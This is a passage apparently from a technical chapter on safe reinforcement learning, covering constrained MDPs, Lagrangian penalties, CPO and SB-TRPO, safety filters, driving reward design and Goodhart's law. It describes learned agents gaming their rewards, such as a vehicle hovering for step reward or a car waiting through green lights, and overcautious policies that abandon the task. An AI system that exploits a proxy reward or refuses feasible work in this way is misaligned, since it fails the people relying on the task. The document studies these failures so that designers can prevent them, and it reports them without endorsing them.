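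With a deadline, designers must also specify whether the system has to be in the target at some point before the deadline or at the deadline itself. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these requirements. Under its definitions, any state from which the system can safely be in the target at the deadline also allows it to meet the looser requirement. The reverse is not true, because a vehicle may be able to pass through the target at step 50 but be unable to stop there or return by a deadline at step 200.

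A *reach-avoid-stay* problem requires the system to remain in the target after arriving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) treats this as a separate problem. Staying is a safety property that applies from arrival onward, so the target must contain states from which the controller can keep the system inside it. For the parking space, the designer could require the car to be nearly stationary as well as inside the lines.

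A *stabilize-avoid* problem requires the system to settle at the goal while avoiding danger, and designers want V and h together to achieve this. But the progress condition does not guarantee that the system reaches the goal in finite time. If V = ½r² and falls at exactly the required rate, a vehicle 20 metres away takes about 10.6 time units to come within 0.1 metres. It never reaches the exact point, so a practical completion criterion needs a tolerance.

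Begzadić and colleagues use a reach-avoid value as a safety filter for systems that have other work to do before returning to base. A drone, for example, may explore as long as it can still get back to its charging station before the deadline. The filter's single condition requires the drone both to avoid danger and to return on time, whereas the quadratic program with V and h lets the controller give up progress toward the goal. As the deadline approaches, the drone can return on time from fewer positions, so the filter eventually steers it home.

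## Penalties for unsafe actions and the loss of task performance

The overcautious controllers in Pan and colleagues' tests came from the most common framework for safe reinforcement learning, the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the environment returns a *cost* as well as a reward. The cost measures harm, such as a collision, and the designer sets a limit d on its expected total. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

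maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the policy's expected return and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. The designer doesn't have to decide how many dockings would make up for a collision, only how many collisions are acceptable.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard method, which turns the limit into a penalty. It introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and trains the policy to maximize the *Lagrangian*:

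L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximizing the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of a step. Each unit of cost subtracts λ from the reward.

### When the price is too low or too high

Suppose docking earns 100, each collision has a cost of 1, and safe steps earn nothing. Training can produce three policies.

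| Policy | Expected reward | Expected collisions | Penalized return | Best policy when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approach | 95 | 0.30 | 95 − 0.30λ | λ is below 60 |
| Careful approach | 80 | 0.05 | 80 − 0.05λ | λ is between 60 and 1,600 |
| Hover | 0 | 0 | 0 | λ is above 1,600 |

A low penalty for unsafe actions makes the reckless policy best, while a very high one makes it best to hover and not attempt the task. Hovering earns no reward, but it is the only policy here without any risk.

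A limit of 0.1 collisions per attempt permits the careful approach but not the fast one. A vehicle that chose the fast approach at random in one attempt out of five would average exactly 0.1 collisions and earn 83 instead of 80. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a constrained problem may need this kind of randomness to meet its limits exactly.

### How the price moves during training

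Designers rarely know the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d)

Here α is a step size, and λ stops at zero if the update would make it negative. The penalty weight λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

If α = 180 in the docking example and training immediately finds the best policy for each penalty, the penalty starts at 0 and rises by 36 per update, to 36 and then 72, because the fast approach exceeds the limit by 0.2. At 72 the vehicle switches to the careful approach, which is 0.05 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 9 per update, to 63 and then 54. At 54 the fast approach is best again, and the penalty jumps to 90. From then on, the vehicle uses the fast approach in one round out of five. It averages exactly 0.1 collisions over many rounds, but in each round it is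 either too dangerous or more careful than it needs to be.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control engineering to explain such swings. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. They dampen the swings by adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both the original rule and this one as special cases of a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances.

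Solving for the best multiplier at each step would not help by itself. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth response that can begin before the policy exceeds the limit. On HASARD, a set of safety tasks in a first-person video game, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within the limit.

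*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, and none was best on all of them. It counted a policy as safe if its cost per episode stayed below 25, so a robot could touch a hazard several times and still pass.

If the cost limit is zero, the penalty weight λ can never fall, because the cost is never negative. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that the result then depends heavily on the starting value of λ. In the docking example with α = 180, the careful approach would add 9 to λ at every update. After about 170 updates in all, λ would pass 1,600 and the vehicle would start to hover. Its cost would then be zero and λ would stop changing, so the vehicle would have no incentive to try docking again. Even if a risk-free way to dock exists, a learner that has not found it by then may never find it.

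### How cutting cost too fast limits the reward

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, sets a limit on the cost of unsafe actions instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, measured by the *KL divergence* between the old and new action probabilities. Among the policies within that range that meet the cost limit, CPO picks the one with the highest reward. If none meets the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as much as it can. Wagner and colleagues prove that with a cost limit of zero, this can permanently limit the reward.

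In the example, the agent makes two decisions. It first chooses whether to enter a second state. Only an agent that enters can earn the reward of 1, which discounting reduces to γ. In the second state, the agent chooses between a safe action and one that can cause harm. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action, so it earns γ without causing harm.

Let p be the probability that the agent enters and q the probability that it takes the unsafe action once there. The expected cost is proportional to p × q, so the agent can reduce it by entering less often or by behaving better after entering. The proof that CPO never raises p has three steps:

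1. The initial policy sometimes takes each action. The KL divergence becomes infinite if an update drops such an action completely, so p and q always stay above zero. The cost therefore never reaches zero, and CPO never returns to improving the reward.
2. Suppose an update did raise p. Compare it with an update that makes the same change to q but leaves p alone. The second one has a lower cost, because the agent enters less often and q is above zero. It also changes the policy less, so it is within the allowed range.
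3. The first update therefore did not reduce the cost as much as possible, which contradicts the rule that CPO follows.

An agent that enters half the time at the start can earn at most half the available reward, no matter how reliably it learns to act safely in the second state.

### Asking for only part of the cost reduction

Wagner and colleagues' remedy is to maximize reward at every update while requiring only a fraction β of the cost reduction that the update could achieve. If the current cost is J_c(πₖ) and the lowest cost within range is c*, the new policy must satisfy

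J_c(π) ≤ J_c(πₖ) − β(J_c(πₖ) − c*)

Setting β to 1 gives CPO again. A smaller β leaves the update some freedom to increase the reward.

In a simplified version of the example, p and q both start at 0.5, and a cap of 0.01 on the sum of their squared changes replaces the KL limit.

| First update | p (enters) | q (unsafe action) | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
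| Largest possible cost reduction | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| At least half that reduction (β = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The largest reduction in cost makes the agent both safer and less likely to enter the second state. With β = 0.5, nearly all of the change makes the second state safer, and the agent can enter it more often even though the cost still falls.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to its lowest achievable level for any β above 0 and up to 1. If β is also below 1, the reward converges to the highest level achievable at that cost. The theorem assumes that every update solves its optimization problem exactly, which is impossible for large neural networks.

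The practical algorithm, SB-TRPO, calculates one step that would increase reward fastest and another that would reduce cost fastest. It then mixes them, giving the cost step just enough weight to meet the requirement. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the mixture reduces cost whenever that is possible. It also does not lower the reward if β is below 1 and the cost step alone would not lower it.

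### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO with β = 0.75 against ten other methods in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The other methods all had a cost limit of zero. The table shows averages for two of the seven tasks. In Car Circle, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle without leaving a permitted area. In Point Goal, a simple robot must reach goals among hazards.

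| Method | Car Circle: reward | Car Circle: cost | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Point Goal: episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 13 | 18 | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 8.7 | 22 | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| Stooke and colleagues' method | 1.3 | 27 | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
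| CUP (corrects each update towards the limit) | 9.6 | 48 | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

CPO had the lowest cost of these methods in Point Goal, but its reward was negative, which means the robot made no progress towards its goals. CUP had three times the reward and six times the cost of SB-TRPO. On each of two further tasks, in which a robot must push a box to a target, eight of the ten methods compared with SB-TRPO had negative rewards, while SB-TRPO's rewards were 0.43 and 0.53.

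SB-TRPO did not perform best on every task. When a simulated swimmer had to move forward under a speed limit, the P3O method earned a reward of 110 at a cost of 0.22, compared with 49 and 0.87 for SB-TRPO, although more of P3O's episodes included violations. SB-TRPO's cost also stayed well above zero on the harder tasks. A third of its Point Goal episodes included a violation, which would be unacceptable if each one were a real accident. Wagner and colleagues attribute this shortfall partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend additional safeguards when the robot is in use.

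The competing methods were also tested with a looser cost limit of 15. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly worsened. On the easier tasks, the robots used up the extra allowance without gaining much more reward. Loosening the limit therefore did not reliably help the robots complete their tasks.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one can hide information that the policy needs in order to learn. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

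Suppose a filter limits a vehicle near the port to 1 metre per second, and the best speed for docking is 0.5. Whether the policy proposes 2 or 5 metres per second, the vehicle moves at 1, with the same next state and the same reward. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that increases this estimate. An accurate critic gives 2 and 5 the same value, so training gives the policy no signal to lower its proposal. The vehicle keeps approaching at 1 metre per second instead of slowing to 0.5.

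The designer can instead make the filter part of the policy, so that the critic only rates actions that the vehicle performs. The critic can then rate 0.5 above 1. But training also has to calculate how the filtered action changes when the proposal changes. For proposals between 2 and 5, the filtered action does not change, so the policy again receives no signal.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy, and that some algorithms with random policies learn identically in both designs. The designs differed for an algorithm with a deterministic policy, which they tested on balancing a pendulum, flying a quadrotor, managing a building's energy and navigating around obstacles. Placing the filter outside worked clearly better on the last three tasks, and several training runs with the filter inside failed to converge.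 An imperfect critic may help when the filter is outside, because its errors leave a gradient for the policy to follow.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1 and an executed speed of 1 metre per second, proposing 5 metres per second incurs a penalty of 16 and proposing 2 incurs a penalty of 1, so the policy learns to slow down. Comparable corrections inside the policy fixed that design's convergence problems and improved results on all four tasks, but the design took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

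Like any added reward, the penalty can distort the task. In the navigation task, the shortest routes ran close to obstacles, where every correction slightly lowered the return of the algorithm with a random policy. In the pendulum task, a large penalty weight sometimes made performance much worse.

### Can a filtered policy match the best safe one?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) argues that filtering need not reduce performance. Its theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the system to a state from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding failure.

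Such a filter makes any policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. The behaviours available with the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones, and the best of them achieves as much reward as the best policy trained under the safety constraint. A learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary problems also does so with the filter in place.

This is consistent with the work on action aliasing. If a policy proposes 5 metres per second when 1 is best, task performance doesn't suffer, because the filter corrects the speed. Aliasing matters when the filter would allow the best action but the algorithm cannot find it. The theorem assumes that the algorithm eventually finds it, but gives no bound on how long that takes.

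Even perfect filtering does not correct a reward that favours hovering, and neither does removing illegal actions. A filter stricter than necessary can also block the only route to the port.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. One simulates a proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can then reach a state known to be safe. With this filter, the car had no violations during training in five runs on each of two tasks. Its final return matched or exceeded those of CPO and of an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended after a violation. The check was reliable partly because a stationary car is safe, which gives it a simple fallback that an aircraft lacks.

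*RECREG* (2026) warns that a filter learned during training may let unsafe actions through early on, and that the policy can then get stuck proposing them because they earned a high reward. The filter may also intervene unnecessarily.

A policy that learns with a filter may come to depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot with a filter based on a barrier function to reach a goal among obstacles, then tested the robot in 1,000 random layouts.

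| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and a penalty for unsafe proposals | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the robot trained with only the filter did worse than one that had never had any protection. This would be expected from action aliasing, since the robot's unsafe proposals had never had consequences. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the same filter in place after training.

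### Comparing two actions at one decision point

Penalties and filters discourage unsafe actions, but neither directly shows the controller which safe action would still complete the task. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built training data that directly shows such actions to models that interpret images and text and carry out household tasks in a simulator.

In one task, the agent must take a peach from the fridge and put it on a dirty plate. To do this safely, it has to wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. An agent trained to imitate safe attempts did both, but then kept placing the peach on the plate and never declared the task finished. Lee and colleagues label this a stall and count it as a failure. Another agent, which learned from comparisons between whole safe and unsafe attempts, finished quickly by putting the peach on the still-dirty plate. Such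 comparisons do not show which choice made an attempt unsafe, because whole attempts differ in many ways.

SafeBranch instead compares two actions in the same situation:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the simulator detects a safety violation.
2. A second model identifies the step responsible and writes a short piece of advice.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent uses the advice to choose a different action.
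4. A third model checks that the new action removes the hazard and still makes progress on the task.
5. Training raises the probability of the new action relative to the old one, with the advice removed so that the agent learns to manage without it.

The fourth step excludes actions that are safe only because the agent stops working on the task.

Lee and colleagues tested the agents on 32 household tasks held out from training and on 138 variants with unfamiliar target objects.

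| Training | 32 tasks: completed | 32 tasks: completed safely | 138 variants: completed | 138 variants: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 3.1% | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| Imitation of safe actions | 59.4% | 21.9% | 75.5% | 43.4% |
| Comparison of whole attempts | 65.6% | 0% | 74.8% | 7.5% |
| SafeBranch | 59.4% | 28.1% | 69.4% | 46.9% |

On the 32 tasks, SafeBranch increased safe completions from 1 to 9 and reduced unsafe completions from 20 to 10. Unfinished tasks rose from 11 to 13, so most of the gain came from doing the same work more safely. On the variants, the completion rate fell more, by about 11 percentage points, and imitation alone produced most of the improvement in safety.

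The 32-task results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tasks to choose which version of each agent to report. The method also needs a simulator that can detect violations and return to an exact earlier state. For a physical robot, Lee and colleagues suggest that a person or a monitor could stop an unsafe action before it happens and supply a safe one for comparison, but they have not tested this.

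## What published driving rewards prefer

The relative weights of collisions and progress in a driving reward determine whether the best policy is overly cautious or reckless. To examine the weights researchers had chosen, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They worked out the reward function in detail for ten of them, mostly by writing to the researchers.

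### Rewards for a style of driving

Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, and two more arguably did. Some designers rewarded the car for passing other vehicles or keeping far away from them. Others penalized it for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, not steering straight or having its turn signal on. The behaviour these rewards encourage often goes with good driving, but sometimes good driving requires the opposite. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

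Terms of the true objective can also conflict, but Knox and colleagues use fuel to explain why that is less of a problem. A penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But if the designers weight both outcomes correctly, the crash counts for far more than the fuel, so the best policy accelerates. Trading one true outcome for another can improve the drive as a whole, while giving up safety for a better position in the lane improves only the score. The latter is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

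Of the ten rewards that the researchers examined closely, eight were shaped. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping, that the best policy would stay the same. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of them, about a racing game, reported that the car missed the fastest line partly because its shaped reward favoured the centre of the track.

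Only three of the eight papers reported the return of their trained policies. For the other five, it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from a bad reward or from incomplete learning.

### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and under seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return.

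The table shows five of these seven and, in the last row, one of the two that ranked the drives correctly.

| Main terms of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre travelled, −2 for leaving the lane | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed in km/h at every step, −100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Speed in m/s at every step, −10 for a collision | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
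| Up to 1 per step for matching a desired speed, −1 for a collision | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Penalty for missing a target speed, reward for distance from obstacles, −50 for a collision | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision, −0.01 per step | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Under the reward in the second row, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 every tenth of a second. Half a kilometre takes 30 seconds and earns 18,000. Hitting a vehicle subtracts 100, which is less than the car earns in a fifth of a second, and one second in the oncoming lane subtracts another 1,000.

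When reward builds up with distance or time, the penalty for a crash must exceed everything the car has earned so far, or driving until it crashes will score higher than staying parked. A penalty that is large enough on a short route may be too small on a long one. In the fifth row, a parked car also loses about 6,000 in reward for missing its target speed for the full six minutes, while the penalty for a collision is 50.

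Knox and colleagues had to assume some details, such as a route length of 1 km where a paper gave none. They expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the conclusions. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would generally favor the crash, because it shrinks a late penalty more than earlier rewards. One of the seven rewards came from the racing game, to which real-world safety standards do not apply.

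### How many crashes a reward accepts

The two remaining rewards rank a certain crash below parking, but they may still favour a drive that carries a high risk of one. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the *indifference point*, the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For the reward in the last row of the table, where the task is to cross an intersection, this gives

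p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. When the two returns are equal, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for every crash and travels another half crossing before the crash itself. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes about once every 0.11 km.

The other reward that passed the first test favours driving over parking even at about one collision per kilometre. For comparison, the researchers multiplied the usual crash rate for American drivers aged 16 or 17 by 37 to estimate the rate for those who are legally drunk, which came to about one crash in 2,000 km. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

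A proxy can thus make a controller reckless as well as timid, like the hovering vehicle. Most of these driving rewards give enough credit for speed or distance to outweigh a crash, so they favor moving even if it ends in one.

These calculations do not show that the trained cars crashed at such rates. A safe arrival earns the most in every row of the table, so the rewards favor driving when a car can arrive reliably. The flaw matters when the car cannot drive safely, perhaps because of bad weather or incomplete training, and not driving is the better choice.

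### The objection that the car will never move

A designer might reply that a realistic collision penalty would stop the car from learning. The penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 for the intersection reward to require 2,000 km per collision. An untrained car that crashed in half its attempts would then average about −90,000, compared with −1 for staying parked. It would correctly learn that its driving was not safe enough and stop driving before it could improve.

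Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low collision penalty and raise it as the car improves. With the intersection reward, a car that crashes in 1% of its attempts earns more reward by driving than by staying parked if the penalty is below about 179. When the car crashes in only 0.1% of attempts, that threshold rises to about 1,800.

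In this scheme the true reward stays fixed, with a risk tolerance that people would accept on real roads. The reduced penalty is a temporary shaping reward. When the penalty reaches its true value, the shaped and true rewards again have the same best policy.

Knox and colleagues did not test this proposal. If the penalty rises faster than the car's driving improves, the car may still stop moving. The controller may also lose what it learned earlier even if the final reward is correct, as Forbes and colleagues found when they phased out an exploration bonus.

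### Eight checks for a reward function

The two tests are among eight checks that a designer can make without choosing a learning algorithm. Failing any of the first five in the table reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a style of driving, with no guarantee about the best policy | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
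| Mismatched preferences | The reward ranks two attempts in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies misbehave in a way that earns reward | The racing car that favoured the track centre |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something people care about, such as the passengers' experience | 10 of 10 |
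| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome, as penalties for collisions and for repair costs partly do | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

Trial and error may explain why the survey found no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. But a reward tuned this way may suit only one algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separate shaping reward, and also when a car's behaviour shows the designers that they misunderstood what they wanted.

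One proposal is to express every outcome in money, so that collisions, delays and fuel can be compared on one scale. Governments already do this for small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### Slow following and waiting at green lights

Shaping remains common in driving. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, warn that combining it with safety rewards can trap a policy in a local optimum, such as following other vehicles at low speed indefinitely, which lets the car stay near the lane centre without risking an overtake. They consider task completion the primary requirement but still see shaping as useful until researchers find a better way to train, provided that designers check for side effects.

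In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed similar behaviour in experiments with Roach, a popular driving agent for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward depends on how closely the car matches a speed, position and heading prescribed by hand-written rules. At a red light the prescribed speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward for speed. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward during the next red one. In many training runs the policies eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policies slowed down as they approached a green light.

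The researchers replaced this reward with one based on route completion. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just covered, multiplied by factors below 1 if it is breaking a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the attempt, and collisions and red-light violations also subtract 1. The car earns nothing while it waits and at most 100 over a whole route.

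The performance measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The result depended on the *mini-batch* size, the number of samples the algorithm uses for each policy update.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

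The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped when mini-batches were small, but with large ones the policy trained on it got stuck and did not drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car still scored well for position and heading. Larger mini-batches make it easier to train on more data, and with 300 million samples the policy trained on route completion reached a driving score of 64. A planner with hand-written rules scored 73, though it had information about the test scenarios that the learned policy did not.

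Removing the shaping does not help if no term for progress remains. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier reward that only penalized collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy for this reward is to stand still. The car learned to drive only because its training also included imitation of human drivers, and because the other vehicles replayed recorded journeys and would hit a stationary car.

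### The parked-car test on newer rewards

Many recent designs count arrivals and collisions separately. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists 26 papers that reward reaching the goal. It also lists a small bonus for each step without a collision, much like the step reward in the docking task.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), each car receives 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The simpler of two rewards in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 2 for the goal and subtracts 0.5 for either failure. One can easily repeat Knox and colleagues' calculations for these rewards and for route completion, assuming the crashed car goes no further.

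| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Driving beats parking if crashes are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion, −1 for a collision | 49 | 0 | 100 | No limit |
| 1 for the goal, −0.75 for a collision | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 57% of attempts |
| 2 for the goal, −0.5 for a collision | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 80% of attempts |

The two rewards with a separate bonus for arrival rank crashing below parking, but driving still scores higher than parking at crash rates far above what any road user would accept. In the first, the attempt continues after a collision, so a car that hits something and still arrives earns 0.25, which is more than it would earn by staying parked.

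The more complex reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* raises the collision penalty to 3. On the goal and collision terms alone, driving would then score higher than parking only if fewer than 40% of attempts ended in a crash. A full calculation would also have to include the reward's seven other terms, including some for speed and lane position.

The route-completion reward fails even the first test. Jaeger and colleagues keep its collision penalty small so that an untrained car does not score worse by starting to drive than by staying still. Most of the deterrent comes from losing the reward for the rest of the route, which is worth 50 points at the halfway mark but almost nothing just before the destination. In their tests, the policy still had far fewer collisions than Roach, although it had also trained on 30 times as many samples.

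*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. A segment normally earns reward for progress, reduced for faults such as poor lane alignment. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole segment scores −5, which is worse than standing still. The car keeps its reward from earlier segments, however, so over a long drive, making progress and then crashing could still score higher than standing still throughout.

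Other recent rewards combine outcomes with shaping. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives separate final rewards for success, collisions and leaving the road, and at every step adds a speed reward and a penalty for distance from the lane centre. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) still sets its weights by trial and error over repeated training runs, giving priority to collision avoidance and then to task completion.

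### A driving score that favoured stopping early

Researchers can also report completion and collisions separately when they test a policy, whatever reward they used in training. A single success rate would not show whether the failures were crashes or unfinished routes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports both measures for several versions of a risk-aware reward. At one traffic density, the collision rate was 42.5% with one version and 35.5% with another.

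CARLA's driving score combines the two, and Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found that on long routes it favoured stopping early. Suppose a car's infractions multiply its score by I for every kilometre it drives. After a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score is

100 × x × I^(xL)

The first part grows steadily with distance, while the second shrinks exponentially. The score is highest at x = −1/(L ln I), or at the end of the route if this value exceeds 1. The researchers estimated I = 0.43 and L = 10.3 km for their own system, so the best stopping point is about 1.2 km into the route. Stopping there gives an expected score of about 4.2, compared with about 0.02 for driving the whole route.

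In one test, researchers made a self-driving car stop after about 1.5 km. Its average route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%, but its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The car had learned by imitation, so the higher score for completing less of the route came from the scoring method, not from a training reward.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by I itself, so the penalty depends on the infraction rate instead of the number of infractions. At a constant infraction rate, the score then rises in proportion to distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalized score for long routes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), a later version of the CARLA benchmark also revised its infraction penalty to encourage cars to complete the route.

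Even a correct average of route completion may not show how often passengers arrive. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes. *PlanT 2.0* also reports a success rate on a set of short routes. By that measure, the first car would score zero and the second 50%, provided it committed no infractions.

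## How stronger optimisation separates a proxy from the goal

A safe arrival earns the most under every driving reward that Knox and colleagues tabulated, so a designer who watched only competent cars would see reward and good driving rise together. But a proxy that tracks the goal across ordinary behaviour can still fail once training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

Suppose an early policy makes 1,000 attempts at the docking task and earns a step reward of 0.5 per safe step, with no bonus. In 500 attempts it crashes after four safe steps and earns 2. In 499 it docks at step 20 and earns 10. In the remaining attempt it hovers until step 200 and earns 100. The designers score a docking as 1, hovering as 0 and a crash as −1. Across all the attempts, the correlation between the step reward and the designers' score is 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

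The table shows what happens if the designers rank the attempts by step reward and keep only the best.

| Attempts kept | Average step reward | Average designers' score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.00 |
| Best 500 | 10.2 | 1.00 |
| Best 10 | 19 | 0.90 |
| Best 1 | 100 | 0 |

Mild selection for reward helps because it removes the crashes. But among the 500 attempts with the highest reward, the correlation between reward and task completion is −1, because these attempts differ only in whether the vehicle docks or hovers, and hovering gets more reward. Training similarly makes high-reward behaviour more frequent, and it can continue until the vehicle hovers in every attempt.

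*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for language models, in which the highest-scoring of three outputs has a probability of only 2% before training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) recalculates the correlation over a moving window during training and treats a fall as a warning sign. This method requires a separate measurement of the true reward.

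El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether extra selection on a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can worsen results on the goal.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

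| Type | How the measure and the goal separate | Docking example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | A noisy sensor makes some attempts look steadier than they were |
| Extremal | The highest scores occur only where the usual relationship no longer holds | The highest step rewards come from hovering, which is rare in ordinary attempts |
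| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Skilled pilots fly smoothly, but flying smoothly does not bring a vehicle to the port |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A contractor tunes the vehicle for the acceptance test alone |

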